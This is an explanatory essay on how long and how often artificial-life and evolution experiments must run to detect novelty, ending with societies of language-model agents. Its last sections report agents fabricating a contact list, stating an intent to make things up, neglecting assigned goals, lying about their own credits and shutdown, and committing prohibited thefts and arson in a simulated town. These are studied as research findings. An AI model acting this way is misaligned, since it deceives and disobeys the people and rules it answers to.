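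The median can also mislead. Dolson, Vostinar and colleagues point out in *The MODES Toolbox* that it will rise if just over half of the components persist unchanged, even though the rest of the population may be accumulating nothing. *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025) objects that researchers choose the components arbitrarily and that the counters ignore a component that acquires a new function.

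### Four simpler measures

Dolson and colleagues designed MODES (Measurements of Open-ended Dynamics in Evolving Systems) to be easier to apply. The researcher looks ahead a fixed number of generations, rather than running a shadow, and keeps only the components that still have descendants by then. The researcher then applies four measures to these components.

| Measure | What it records |
|---|---|
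| Change | Components that were absent at the previous time point |
| Novelty | Components that have never appeared before in the run |
| Complexity | The number of genome sites that matter for fitness, in the component with the most |
| Ecology | Diversity, taking into account how evenly individuals are spread over the components |

A world that cycles between two old states keeps changing but produces nothing new. The activity statistics don't measure complexity, so a world could pass their test even if its organisms stayed simple.

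The look-ahead period has to suit the population size. Without selection, the median time until a whole population descends from one member of an earlier generation is about 2N generations, which is 200 generations for 100 individuals and 12,800 for 6,400. If a researcher used the same period for both, a greater number of useless lineages would survive it in the larger world, making that world look more inventive than it was. Selection shortens these times considerably, so shorter periods can work in practice.

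Dolson and colleagues also advise fitting growth curves statistically, because a graph that seems to have levelled off may still be rising. According to the 2025 study of random Boolean networks, MODES suits only certain systems.

### Tierra's programs grew longer but not more complex

Standish, in *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution*, measured how much of a Tierra program's code actually matters. Tierra has 32 different instructions. If ω programs of length ℓ all behave in the same way, the complexity of each is

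C = ℓ − log₃₂ ω,

measured in instructions. Suppose a program has 80 instructions, of which 20 could be anything without changing what it does. There are then 32²⁰ equivalent programs, and its complexity is 60. To decide whether two programs behave alike, Standish had programs from the run interact in pairs and compared the results.

The run executed 6 billion instructions. Program length rose from 80 instructions to 526 within the first 1.4 billion, but complexity did not rise, so length was a misleading measure of progress. One program that appeared after 3.3 billion instructions was 397 instructions long but had a complexity of only 34, compared with about 70 for the 80-instruction ancestor.

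Standish cautions that this was not an especially long run. Ray's *Macro-Evolution* (1995) describes Tierra runs that barely changed for up to 1.44 billion instructions before changing abruptly.

Tierra did not penalise long programs in this run, because it gave each program processor time in proportion to its length. Standish's follow-up, *The influence of parsimony and randomness on complexity growth in Tierra*, made processor time proportional to ℓ^p, where ℓ is program length, and varied p from 0.9 to 1. A lower p favours shorter programs. Complexity peaked at a p of about 0.95 to 0.96, where one run produced a program nearly twice as complex as the ancestor within its first 50 million instructions. But after 4.1 billion instructions, only simple programs appeared in that run. With p = 1, programs grew until one filled more than half the memory and could no longer copy itself.

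This was a small pilot study, so the exact position of the peak is uncertain. It suggests that changing one rule can raise the complexity a world reaches without keeping that complexity growing.

### How strict the condition for reproduction should be

Chromaria gives clearer evidence that the rules matter, because its designers varied one rule while keeping the world the same size. Its creatures are small coloured shapes steered by evolved neural networks. To reproduce, a creature has to find a patch of ground that matches its colours and plant itself there. Its body then becomes part of the ground, which changes where later creatures can plant themselves. A queue holds at most 100 parents, which take turns reproducing.

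In *How the Strictness of the Minimal Criterion Impacts Open-Ended Evolution*, Soros, Cheney and Stanley ran this world 50 times from the same starting creature. Each run lasted 350,000 reproductions and took five to seven days. They sorted the creatures into 216 possible colour types and counted how many types each run ever produced.

| Colour match required | Runs | Colour types produced (average) | What happened |
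|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10 | 51 | Very little change |
| 87.5% | 20 | 178.5 | Steady, coherent change |
| 75% | 10 | 216 | The widest range of behaviour |
| No condition | 10 | 216 | Chaos at first, then complete stagnation |

Under the strictest condition, hardly any creature could differ from the original magenta and blue and still reproduce. With no condition, creatures had no need to plant themselves, and mutation gradually destroyed the ability. In all ten runs, they eventually stopped trying, and the visible world stopped changing.

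Counting colour types would not have revealed this collapse, because the runs without a condition produced every type before they stagnated. The count also can't show whether the 75% worlds would have kept producing novelty, because they had already produced all 216 types.

Soros and colleagues suggest that a longer run might compensate for an overly strict condition, so the 95% worlds may have been slow rather than stuck. More time would not have helped the worlds without a condition. The experiment did not test whether more room would have helped, because the limit of 100 parents never changed.

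### Geb worlds of different sizes

Channon later tested the effect of size directly, again in Geb. Two limits restrict complexity there: the world's side length, L, which caps the population at L², and the maximum number of neurons per agent, M. Channon combined four world sizes with neuron limits of 20, 40, 80 and 160, for a total of 320 runs across 16 combinations.

Channon measured an agent's complexity by counting the different genes involved in building its neural network. Each run's score was the complexity of the most complex agent alive at each moment, averaged over the third million time steps.

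Raising the neuron limit alone increased complexity at first, but the gains shrank towards zero. The same happened when Channon enlarged the world alone. When both limits rose together, complexity kept rising across the whole range. A formula that fits this pattern closely is

complexity = a + b × softmin(ln L, ln M),

where a and b are constants fitted to the data. The softmin function is a smooth version of "the smaller of the two", defined as softmin(x, y) = −ln(e^(−x) + e^(−y)). Putting in the logarithms gives a simpler form:

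complexity = a + b ln[LM/(L + M)].

If M is much larger than L, the fraction is close to L, and raising M further has almost no effect. If both double, the fraction doubles and complexity rises by b ln 2. The table uses this gain as its unit and starts from the smallest world, where L = 10 and M = 20.

| Neuron limit M | Gain if the side stays at 10 | Gain if the side doubles each time (10, 20, 40, 80) |
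|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 40 | 0.26 | 1 |
| 80 | 0.42 | 2 |
| 160 | 0.50 | 3 |
| Unlimited | 0.58 | No ceiling found |

Giving the agents in the smallest world unlimited neurons would therefore help less than doubling both limits once. Societies of language-model agents may similarly be limited by both the number of agents and the ability of each.

### What logarithmic growth costs

In Geb, doubling both limits always adds the same amount of complexity. Increasing both tenfold adds about 3.3 times that amount, whether the world's side grows from 10 to 100 or from 1,000 to 10,000.

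Going from the smallest world to the largest took three doublings of the side length and raised the maximum population from 100 to 6,400. To gain as much again, Channon would need a world with a side of 640, which has room for 409,600 agents, each with up to 1,280 neurons. The same gain after that would require room for about 26 million agents, each with up to 10,240 neurons. If computation is proportional to the number of agents times the number of neurons, each of these steps needs about 500 times as much as the last. Channon's runs already took years, so the next step would take centuries on the same hardware. It could take even longer, because a larger world may need more time steps to reach its ceiling.

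These figures assume that the formula holds far outside the range Channon tested. Three doublings are also too few to rule out other kinds of slow growth.

Channon considered two ways the result might be misleading. One is that more neurons might simply allow useless genes to accumulate. If so, raising the neuron limit alone should have kept complexity rising, but it didn't, which is good evidence against this explanation.

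The other possibility is that a larger population has a higher maximum complexity simply because it has more agents, just as the tallest person in a city is usually taller than the tallest in a village. Channon rejects this because complexity levelled off when only the world grew. This reply is less convincing because the neuron limit may have capped the most complex agents. If agents' complexity had an exponential tail, the maximum among N agents would grow roughly as ln N until it reached the neuron limit. Raising both the world size and the neuron limit would then produce logarithmic growth even if typical agents were no more complex. Comparing the median agent's complexity across worlds of different sizes would help settle whether this explains the growth.

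It is also unclear what the extra complexity does. Channon could describe the first successful species in the earlier runs and some of the rebels that evolved to attack it. Members of that species turned in tight circles while trying to fight and mate. Most later agents were too complicated to interpret. Channon thinks logarithmic growth would be enough to produce more complex behaviour than artificial life has shown so far, but almost certainly not enough to produce anything comparable to nature in a feasible time.

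### Indefinite scalability

No artificial world can grow in complexity forever, because every computer has finite memory. The computer scientist David Ackley therefore proposed a different standard, indefinite scalability. A system meets this standard if, every time its complexity reaches a ceiling, adding resources such as memory or space raises that ceiling without a major redesign.

A finite number of experiments can't prove this, so Channon recommends that researchers state how far they have checked. Geb meets the standard within the range checked, which is worlds with a side of up to 80 and agents with up to 160 neurons.

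Packard and colleagues describe indefinite scalability as essentially a necessary condition for open-ended evolution. They also give a more demanding version, in which the complexity a world can hold grows in proportion to its space and running time. The complexity of Geb's best individual grows far more slowly than that, but the two measures are not directly comparable, because a world can hold more complexity by having more kinds of individuals as well as more complex ones.

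### More computing power or a missing mechanism

*Practical Steps Toward Indefinite Scalability* argues that limited computing power is at least part of what holds artificial life back, and cites the Geb result as evidence. It compares the field to neural networks before 2012, which had a reputation as a second-best method until researchers trained a much larger one, AlexNet, on graphics processors. Artificial life might make a similar leap, though the article calls this far from certain.

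The comparison with AlexNet only partly supports the case for scale, because AlexNet also used several new training methods and a large dataset. Adding processors doesn't necessarily create a larger world. One company ran evolutionary searches on more than a million processors, but such large searches usually keep their populations or individuals almost isolated from one another. Ecology and social behaviour require individuals to interact, so the processors would have to exchange information constantly.

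The other view is that these worlds lack some mechanism that extra room can't supply. Standish reports that a common explanation for Tierra and Avida is that their programs quickly exhaust what a simple environment offers. Complexity did increase when researchers set Avida to reward programs for a series of arithmetic tasks. Dolson and colleagues also describe later Chromaria experiments that removed one feature at a time. Change and novelty depended on creatures having to meet a condition to reproduce, on new kinds of creature creating new ways to meet it, and on creatures deciding for themselves how to interact with the world.

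Large cellular automata, which are grids of cells that all update by the same local rule, can stagnate despite having plenty of room. *Towards Large-Scale Simulations of Open-Ended Evolution in Continuous Cellular Automata* (Chan, 2023) used Lenia, a cellular automaton in which moving patterns can behave like living creatures. The grid had 512 by 1,024 cells, and each pattern carried its own genes, which could mutate. With a high mutation rate, the world went through a creative phase with many different patterns, but then fast-expanding patterns took over and destroyed the rest.

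Chan tried to prevent this with a rule that penalised patterns for growing too large, but long thin patterns that avoided the penalty came to dominate instead. A related system, Flow Lenia, prevents such explosions by keeping the total amount of matter constant. In a world twice as large that started with 144 species, a few species and alliances still came to dominate. Chan recommends changing the rules, for example by making creatures collect energy to survive, but also expects more complex behaviour to need bigger worlds and longer runs.

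Researchers name the major transition as missing more often than any other mechanism. In a major transition, individuals that used to reproduce separately become parts of a larger individual that reproduces as a whole, as single cells did when they formed multicellular animals. Channon considers such transitions perhaps the most promising route to faster-than-logarithmic growth.

Moreno and Ofria (2021), in *Exploring Evolved Multicellular Life Histories in a Open-Ended Digital Evolution System*, produced something close to a major transition. Their digital cells live on a grid and collect a resource they need to reproduce. A parent cell can keep its daughter cell in its group or expel it to start a new one, and cells can detect whether a neighbour belongs to their group.

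Cells in the interior of groups evolved to reproduce less than those at the edge, and cells shared more resources with relatives than with strangers. These traits evolved even in worlds that did not reward cells for forming groups of a particular size. In one strain, 15% of cell deaths were self-destruction. To check whether such traits were useful, Moreno and Ofria disabled some of them and had the altered strains compete with the originals. One strain whose cells exchanged messages won all 20 contests against a version that could not exchange them.

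These results didn't require an enormous world. *Practical Steps Toward Indefinite Scalability* used an extended version of the same system, with four grids of 45 by 45 cells in each batch. That makes 8,100 cells, about a quarter more than the 6,400 agents that fit in Channon's largest world. But the designers had built in the ability to form groups and recognise members, and the results amount to one step towards multicellularity rather than an endless series of transitions.

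Researchers using the usual measures could also easily overlook a transition. As Packard and colleagues note, researchers can collect statistics only on the kinds of entity they specify in advance. A record of individual cells' genes might show no unusual novelty when groups of those cells started to reproduce as units.

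## How long a run must last

A world that will never produce anything new looks the same as one whose next innovation hasn't arrived yet. To tell them apart, a researcher needs some estimate of how long the next innovation should take.

### The expected wait for a useful variant

A population of N produces Nμ copies of a useful variant per generation on average, where μ is the chance that a birth produces it. If each copy has a probability P of taking over the population (the fixation probability), a successful one appears on average once every

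1 / (N × μ × P)

generations. The table uses a mutation rate of one in a million births and an advantage of 5%.

| N | Chance that one copy takes over | Expected wait (generations) | Run length for a 95% chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.151 | 664,000 | 2 million |
| 100 | 0.095 | 105,000 | 315,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.095 | 10,500 | 31,500 |
| 10,000 | 0.095 | 1,050 | 3,150 |

Drift gives each copy of the 5% improvement a better chance of taking over in a population of ten than in one of 1,000, but ten programs produce so few variants that the wait is 63 times as long. At the same mutation rate, a variant with no effect takes over once every million generations, and the population of ten acquires the improvement only about 1.5 times as often.

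A successful variant also needs time to spread. *Speed of evolution in large asexual populations with diminishing returns* (2012) estimates this time at ln(2Ns)/s generations, where s is the variant's advantage. For N = 1,000 that is about 92 generations, which is short compared with the wait of 10,500. In very large populations, however, new successful variants appear while earlier ones are still spreading, and they compete. *Beneficial mutation-selection balance and the effect of linkage on positive selection* therefore restricts the formula for the wait to populations in which each variant spreads long before the next one gets established. With the numbers in the table, the wait and the time to spread are equal at roughly 100,000 individuals. Above that size, adding individuals shortens the wait by less than the formula predicts.

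### Why the expected wait is not long enough

Successful variants arrive at random. If the expected wait is w, the chance that none arrives in a run of length T is e^(−T/w). A run as long as the expected wait therefore has a 37% chance of producing none. A run three times as long as the expected wait reduces that chance to 5%, and the last column of the table gives this length. The expected remaining wait doesn't shrink as the run goes on. A population of 1,000 that has gone 10,000 generations without success will still wait another 10,500 on average.

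By the same formula, a run of T generations in which nothing happens rules out, with 95% confidence, only expected waits shorter than T/3. For example, 10,000 uneventful generations are compatible with an innovation that takes 4,000 generations on average.

Behaviour that needs several steps in order takes longer still. Suppose it requires five variants, each with the same expected wait and each useful only after the previous one has taken over. A run three times as long as the expected wait for one step has a 95% chance of including a single step, but only an 18% chance of including all five. A 95% chance of all five requires a run of about nine times that wait, or 96,000 generations for the population of 1,000.

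Researchers rarely know μ for the behaviour they hope to see, and they may not know whether any mutation can produce it. The formula is therefore more useful for comparing designs and judging negative results than for choosing a run length in advance.

### Swarming that took 20,000 generations

In *Evolution of swarming behavior is shaped by how predators attack*, Olson, Knoester and Adami (2013) tested the idea that animals form groups because each one tries to keep others between itself and a predator. In each generation, 250 simulated prey moved for 1,000 time steps. After the first 250 steps, a predator struck every four steps, and prey that survived longer had more offspring. In one version the predator always took prey from the outside of the group, and in another it took the prey nearest a random point.

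Olson usually ran such simulations for 1,200 generations. By then, prey attacked from outside were swarming, but prey attacked at random points were not significantly more clustered than at the start. In *Evolution isn't over until you click stop*, Olson recalls concluding that random attacks did not favour swarming. A colleague who worked on long-term evolution asked whether the runs were long enough. At 2,000 generations the increase in clustering was significant, and by 10,000 the prey were clearly evolving towards swarming. Visible swarms took about 20,000 generations to appear, roughly 20 times as long as under the other kinds of attack.

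The published paper reports only that cohesive swarming took "upwards of 5,000 generations" under random attack. The two accounts are compatible, because at generation 5,000 the average prey had about 11 others nearby, and the paper counts a group as a cohesive swarm only at 15 or more. Prey that faced no attacks stayed dispersed throughout, so drift doesn't explain the slow increase.

Olson and colleagues checked another negative result more carefully. When predators evolved alongside the prey and were equally successful in dense and sparse groups, the prey spread out. The main runs lasted 1,200 generations, but the researchers extended this version to 10,000, and the prey still didn't swarm. The longer run is much better evidence than the original runs, although visible swarming under random attack took twice that many generations.

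### Complex functions in Avida

A longer run does not always make up for a missing step. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003) ran populations of 3,600 Avida programs for about 16,000 generations. They rewarded nine logical operations, none of which the ancestor could perform. The largest reward was for the hardest operation, EQU, which checks whether two inputs match bit by bit.

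EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations. If the chance of evolving it had been the same in every generation, this would imply an expected wait of about 26,000 generations, and a run would need about 77,000 generations to have a 95% chance of reaching EQU. These estimates are crude because a population that has already evolved the simpler operations is much closer to EQU than one that hasn't.

When Lenski and colleagues rewarded only EQU, it evolved in none of 50 populations, even though these populations produced nearly twice as many different programs. On the same assumption of a constant chance, 50 failures rule out expected waits below about 265,000 generations. EQU might have appeared eventually, but rewarding the simpler operations evidently helped more than running ten times longer would have. No single simpler operation was essential, and EQU still evolved in 124 of 360 populations when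 one or two of them were unrewarded.

Fitness was a poor guide to how close a population was to evolving EQU. In the population that the researchers traced in most detail, the mutation just before the one that produced EQU cut fitness by more than half. Only two programs ever had the resulting genome. The harmful mutation was necessary, because reversing it destroyed the new ability.

### Bacteria that took 31,500 generations to use citrate

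The best-known late innovation comes from living bacteria. In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski started twelve identical populations of *E. coli*. Researchers have transferred them to fresh medium every day since, apart from a few interruptions. The bacteria live on a small amount of glucose. The medium also contains plenty of citrate, which *E. coli* normally can't use when oxygen is present.

For more than 30,000 generations, none of the twelve populations used the citrate, though billions of mutations had occurred in each, according to the original study's abstract, reproduced in The Panda's Thumb's *Historical contingency in the evolution of E. coli* (2008). By generation 31,500, citrate users had appeared in one population. Barrick (2025) reports in *Return of the coli* that the experiment resumed in September 2025 at 82,000 generations. In an update at 80,000 generations, Barrick still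 listed only one population that could use citrate.

If the chance per generation were constant, one success in so much evolution would imply an expected wait of about 900,000 generations for a single population. But one event is very little evidence, and it would be consistent with an expected wait of anywhere from about 160,000 to 36 million generations.

The chance also changed over time. Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, inserted the key genetic change into bacteria frozen at different points in the population's history and measured its effect on fitness. In the original ancestor, it seems to have given an advantage of about 1%, though the evidence is weak. Other available mutations helped more, so early citrate users would have lost to competitors that were better at using glucose. The change was harmful in 11 of 23 later strains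 and reduced fitness by more than 20% in five of them.

Further mutations restored the benefit, and when citrate use finally evolved, it gave an advantage of about 2%. By then the population was improving more slowly. Leon and colleagues argue that this slowdown gave the first citrate users time to acquire the mutation that made them much better at using citrate. Stopping the experiment because progress was slowing would have ended it just as the innovation was becoming likely.

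The wait depended heavily on the conditions. In *Rapid Evolution of Citrate Utilization by Escherichia coli by Direct Selection*, Van Hofwegen, Hovde and Minnich (2016) grew *E. coli* with citrate as the only food or with a little glucose or glycerol added. They isolated 46 independent citrate-using mutants. The first useful mutations appeared within as few as 12 generations, and refinements followed within 100. Some cultures had the same glucose and citrate concentrations as Lenski's but were transferred weekly, which left the bacteria without glucose for longer. These cultures evolved citrate use in 40 to 63 days, or about 35 to 55 generations.

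Van Hofwegen and colleagues conclude that the long wait was an artefact of Lenski's set-up. Minnich and Hovde (2025), in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, were still debating what the wait implies about the role of chance in evolution. The two findings are compatible enough for planning an experiment. A short run that rewards a behaviour directly can show that a population is able to reach it, but not how long the behaviour takes to appear without direct reward. In this case, the times with and without direct reward differ by a factor of several hundred.

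### The boundedness illusion

Researchers often decide that a world has stopped improving because its progress curve has flattened. Wiser, Dolson and colleagues (2018), in *The Boundedness Illusion*, tested how reliable this is. They ran ten Avida populations for 200,000 generations with rewards for 77 logical tasks. To each population's fitness they fitted two curves with the same number of adjustable constants. Fitness was measured as the logarithm, to base 2, of how much fitter the population was than its ancestor. One curve rises towards a ceiling:

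w = at/(t + b) + 1.

Here t is time and a and b are the constants. The other is a power law, which slows down but never stops rising:

w = (bt + 1)^a.

The curve with a ceiling fitted far better in all ten cases. The researchers then took the most common program from each population and used it to start ten new runs of another 200,000 generations each. Of these 100 runs, 17 exceeded the ceiling predicted for their population. Those 17 runs came from five of the ten populations.

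The most extreme population had barely improved between generations 80,000 and 200,000. Six of its ten continuations passed the predicted ceiling, and the best ended up more than 20 million times as fit as the ceiling allowed. (Avida's rewards multiply, so such large numbers are less remarkable than they sound.)

Wiser and colleagues also argue on logical grounds that the ten populations can't each have a different ceiling. All ten descended from the same ancestor through an unbroken chain of working programs, so in principle any of them could evolve into any other.

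Of the 100 runs, 83 stayed below their ceilings, so the fitted curve was often a reasonable forecast for the next 200,000 generations. But it was wrong as a claim about what the population could ever reach. The statistical support for the ceilings was also weaker than it looked. The researchers recorded fitness every 20 generations, or 10,000 times per run, but successive measurements of one population are almost the same, so they don't count as 10,000 independent pieces of evidence.

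A rising curve can look flat when its growth slows without stopping. If a score equals the base-10 logarithm of the generation number, it gains a full point between generations 1,000 and 10,000, but only 0.05 of that comes in the last 1,000 generations. That stretch looks like a plateau on a graph, yet the score will gain another full point by generation 100,000.

Progress may also come in jumps. *Evolution in the weak-mutation limit* describes how populations with few useful mutations stay almost unchanged for long periods between quick transitions. With N = 1,000 and the numbers used earlier, a successful variant appears every 10,500 generations and spreads in about 100. A randomly chosen window of 1,000 generations would show no improvement about nine times out of ten.

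Large jumps in fitness also make small gains hard to see on a graph. Four of the Avida continuations looked flat, but their fitness changes ranged from a 2% loss to a gain of more than 35%. By comparison, fitness in Lenski's bacteria rose 60–70% over 50,000 generations. Those bacteria were still adapting after 61,500 generations, although twenty years ago, according to *Microbial Experimental Evolution*, a biologist might have expected them to stop improving after a few thousand.

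Learning agents can mislead researchers in the same way. In 2019 OpenAI trained teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek. The hiders learned to build shelters from boxes, the seekers learned to climb in using ramps, and the hiders learned to lock the ramps away. The researchers expected this to be the last stage. Much later, after about 380 million games, the seekers learned to ride on top of boxes to get into the shelters, and the hiders responded by locking the boxes as well.

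### Testing whether a run was long enough

The simplest way to test whether a run is long enough is to double it, as Olson eventually did several times. If nothing changes in the doubled run, that is still only weak evidence that the original was long enough. In the experiment by Wiser and colleagues, a single continuation exceeded its predicted ceiling only about one time in six. Ten continuations per population were enough to show that half of the ceilings were false.

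Restarting from several earlier points can show whether a late event was pure luck. If it was, copies restarted from early and late points should produce it equally often in the same number of generations. If the population first had to acquire something else, late restarts should succeed more often. Researchers did this with Lenski's bacteria, using samples frozen every 500 generations. No strain from before generation 20,000 evolved citrate use again. Some later strains did, more often when they came from close to the original event. Successes were rare even after months of evolution, so the method can locate the turning point only roughly. It also requires saving the population's state regularly from the first day, which is easy in a sandbox.

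A run without selection, like the shadow run that Bedau and Channon used, matters more the longer the experiment lasts. At a mutation rate of one in a million, a specific useless variant has about a 1% chance of taking over within 10,000 generations, but a 63% chance within a million. Without such a run, a researcher could easily mistake some of these late changes for adaptations.

### What counts as long for language-model agents

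Most language-model agents change only through their memory and their context, which is the text the model receives each time it chooses an action. A run should last at least until the agents' starting instructions and first few experiences no longer dominate what they do.

A group may take much longer to agree than its members take to lose their starting preferences. In Tanaka's neutral naming game, if an agent moves a fifth of the way towards each label it hears, its starting preference has a weight of only about 1% after 20 messages. But a group of 24 such agents takes hundreds of rounds to agree, so a run of 20 rounds would be too short to show agreement.

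Agents with written memories can keep an early experience for much longer. The AI Village, which AI Digest started in April 2025, gives each agent a computer, internet access, a persistent memory and a shared group chat. Tekofsky's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* describes its first nine months, in which 19 models worked on 16 open-ended goals, such as raising money for charity or selling merchandise, and the number of agents grew from 4 to 11.

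The Village's agents ran for nine months, but only on weekdays, for two hours a day at first and four to five later. An agent present throughout would have run for roughly 600 hours, or 26 full days. Together, the agents ran for about 200 agent-days, not much more than the 150 of Emergence World, which lasted 15 days. They also received a new goal every one to four weeks, so the Village was in effect a series of runs of 20 to 80 hours, connected by the agents' memories.

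Some of the agents' behavior would not have shown up in a test of an hour or two. Gemini 2.5 Pro kept misclicking, recorded the failures in its memory as faults in the system, and came to treat each new misclick as another fault. It spent two weeks convinced that it was trapped. GPT-5 and o3 neglected their assigned goals for weeks at a time to work on spreadsheets. o3 also invented a contact list of 93 people, which the other agents came to believe was real, and the group lost more than eight hours to it.

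It is harder to show that running for longer caused these problems. The Village had only one copy of each model, with one memory, so its results can't settle Tekofsky's question of whether a fresh copy of Gemini would have developed the same expectation. A researcher could test this by giving the same task to fresh copies and to copies with memories saved at different points, much as biologists did with the frozen bacteria.

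New models also joined during the nine months. Agents in late 2025 stayed on task longer and made things up less often than those in early 2025, but they were mostly different models, so the comparison gives little evidence about how any one agent changes with experience.

Hashemi and Macy studied a year of posts from Chirper.ai, and these are better evidence of gradual change. But the site has run only once, so we don't know how much the timing of that change would vary between runs.

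### How much activity it takes to see rare behaviour

The waiting-time calculation also works for rare actions by agents, with one agent's step in place of a birth. AI Digest reviewed 109,000 summaries of the Village agents' reasoning and found 64 cases in which an agent said it intended to make something up and then did so. That is about one case in 1,700 summaries. If the cases were independent and equally likely at any time, a test that produced 500 summaries would miss the behaviour about 75% of the time. A 95% chance of seeing it at least once would require about 5,100 summaries.

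The real number is probably higher, since such cases are likely to cluster in certain models and tasks. A test without those models or tasks could run far longer and produce no cases. The count also includes only fabrication that the agents stated in their reasoning, and Tekofsky describes other false claims with no sign of intent.

For behaviour like this, ten agents running for one day may be as informative as one agent running for ten, if the behaviour is equally likely at every step. This does not hold for behaviour that builds up in memory. Ten new agents running for a day and a half would not have reproduced the complaints that Gemini accumulated over two weeks. A long test of a few agents is therefore better for detecting gradual change, while a short test of many agents is better for detecting a rare action that could happen at any moment.

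### Outcomes that settle early

Long runs are not always necessary. In Olson's simulations, prey that were attacked from outside the group evolved to swarm within 1,000 generations. When the predators also evolved and were less successful against dense groups of prey, swarming took only 400 generations. Groups of 24 language-model agents usually agreed on a name within about 15 rounds. In cases like these, selection or imitation pushes strongly in one direction, and the researcher can see the outcome many times in a run of ordinary length.

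The necessary run length also depends on what the researcher measures. In *Long-Term Evolution of Genetic Programming Populations*, Langdon (2017) evolved programs for up to 100,000 generations on a logic problem with 64 test cases. In the first run with 500 programs, the whole population first passed every test in generation 312. No later program could score higher, so a few hundred generations were enough to study whether evolution solves the problem.

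Programs kept growing for thousands of generations after they had solved the problem, some to more than 100 million elements, although the part that affected their answers stayed about the same size. Growth was irregular, with long stretches in which the average program shrank. Langdon found signs of an upper limit on size only in extremely long runs. A researcher who saw only the first few hundred generations could have concluded that programs just keep growing.

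A known maximum, like the 64 tests, is a good reason to believe that a plateau is real. Without one, an early result is more convincing if the researcher disturbs the population and it returns to the same result. Even then, the result may hold only under that run's conditions. When the Village agents competed to play as many games as possible, they announced in the group chat which games they were doing well at, and others switched to those games. AI Digest repeated the task without shared information, and each agent stuck with the first game it tried. More hours would probably have made little difference to those agents.

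## How many separate runs a finding needs

A single run gives only one history of one world, however long it lasts. The researcher has to run more worlds to find out whether they would go the same way. The number of runs needed depends on how firm the claim is, and depends little on the number of agents in each world.

### Why agents in one world do not count separately

Suppose 24 agents play the naming game with the labels Dog and Cat, and all of them end up on Dog. Because the agents copied one another, this run is no more evidence that the model prefers Dog than a single coin toss would be. A group with no preference ends up entirely on Dog in half of the runs that reach agreement. The result would be overwhelming evidence if the agents had chosen independently, since the chance of 24 fair coin tosses all giving Dog is about 1 in 17 million.

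A shared history affects other measurements too. In one Emergence World run, all ten agents ran on Grok 4.1 Fast. On the first day, an agent called Blackbox punched another called Anchor, and Anchor punched back within the minute. An hour later, Flora threatened Anchor and stole its credits, and Anchor threatened Flora in return. Akkil and colleagues report that this kind of retaliation continued for the rest of the run. These five hostile acts belong to one chain that might never have started in another run.

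For an average, such as crimes per agent, let B be the variance between worlds and W the variance between agents within a world. The average over k worlds of N agents each has variance

B/k + W/(kN).

Adding agents to each world shrinks only the second term. With B = 9 and W = 36, one world of 100 agents gives a standard error of about 3.1. Ten worlds of ten agents give 1.1, with the same number of agents in total. (This assumes that B is the same for small and large worlds, which isn't always true.)

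Comparisons between conditions have the same problem. Project Sid's division-of-labour experiment had three runs per condition. With that few runs, there is a 1 in 10 chance that all the runs in either condition would score higher than all the runs in the other by luck alone. With four runs per condition, the chance is 1 in 35. Four is therefore the smallest number of runs per condition that can pass the usual 5% test on ranking alone, regardless of how many agents each run has.

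Whether runs count as separate also depends on the claim. Wiser and colleagues tested predicted ceilings with 100 Avida continuations, which had separate histories after they restarted but came from only ten populations. The continuations are therefore better evidence about what those ten populations could still do than about Avida populations in general.

### What it proves when every run agrees

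If an outcome occurs in a share p of all possible runs, the chance that k independent runs all show it is p^k. The 95% lower bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 0.05^(1/k).

For three runs that is 37%. In other words, three matching runs can't rule out an outcome that fails to appear in most runs.

The same reasoning applies to events that a researcher never observes. If an event doesn't occur in n independent runs, its true rate could still be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is roughly 3/n when n is above about 20. The last column of the table shows how easily a researcher can miss an outcome that occurs in one run out of five.

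| Runs | Lowest plausible rate if every run agrees | Highest plausible rate if it never happens | Chance of missing a 20% outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 95% | 80% |
| 3 | 37% | 63% | 51% |
| 5 | 55% | 45% | 33% |
| 10 | 74% | 26% | 11% |
| 20 | 86% | 14% | 1% |
| 59 | 95% | 5% | practically 0 |
| 100 | 97% | 3% | practically 0 |

A single exception weakens the result considerably. If nine of ten runs agree, the lower bound drops from 74% to 61%.

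The bound also requires the researcher to name the outcome in advance. Three groups with no preference between two labels will all choose the same one a quarter of the time. A researcher who sees this and then asks how often groups choose that label has used the first run to pick the question, so only the other two runs test it.

### Emergence World

Emergence World shows how much runs can differ and how hard the differences are to interpret without a full set of repeats. Akkil and colleagues built a town with more than 40 locations and gave each agent over 120 tools, including tools for punching, stealing and setting fire to buildings, all of which the rules prohibit. Each agent has a role, such as scientist or conflict mediator, and starts with three credits. Its energy falls constantly, recharging costs credits, and it dies if its energy reaches zero. Agents can also vote to change the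 rules or remove one another, and a proposal needs 70% approval.

Five worlds of ten agents ran for up to 15 days each. Four worlds each used a different model, and the fifth mixed all four. The roles, rules and starting conditions were identical. The crime totals below come from the company announcement by Akkil and colleagues, and the other figures come from their paper. A crime is a successful punch, theft or arson.

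| World | Agents alive at the end | Crimes | Votes | Confirmed deceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 332 on 58 proposals, 98% in favour | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | a moderate number, 55–85% in favour | 5 |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 | the most of any world, with approval near 55% | 12 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 (extinct in about 4 days) | 183 | few | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 (extinct within 7 days) | 2 | none | 0 |

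The GPT-5-mini agents died because they neglected to keep themselves alive. The Claude agents added 32 articles to their constitution and committed no crimes, but they also had the most confirmed deceptions. Typically, an agent told others that it had no credits and was about to shut down when the records showed it still had some. The deception counts overstate the number of separate incidents because a lie sent to five agents counts five times. The researchers estimate that the 29 messages flagged in the Claude world, including 11 from experiments the agents had declared in advance, came from about six episodes.

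Some of the published figures conflict. The paper's per-agent figures for the mixed world add up to 237 violations, but the announcement lists 352 crimes. The Claude world has the highest civic participation in the announcement, while the mixed world has the most votes and proposals in the paper. The two accounts may use different definitions or different runs, but neither explains these differences.

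Akkil and colleagues report that the worlds had clearly diverged within the first week, and that their broad outcomes were essentially fixed by then. They suggest that early data might predict how a long run will end. This is reasonable to test on new runs, but it doesn't hold for everything they measured. In their daily counts, the first flagged deception in the Claude world appears on the tenth day, so a one-week run would have shown neither deception nor crime in that world.

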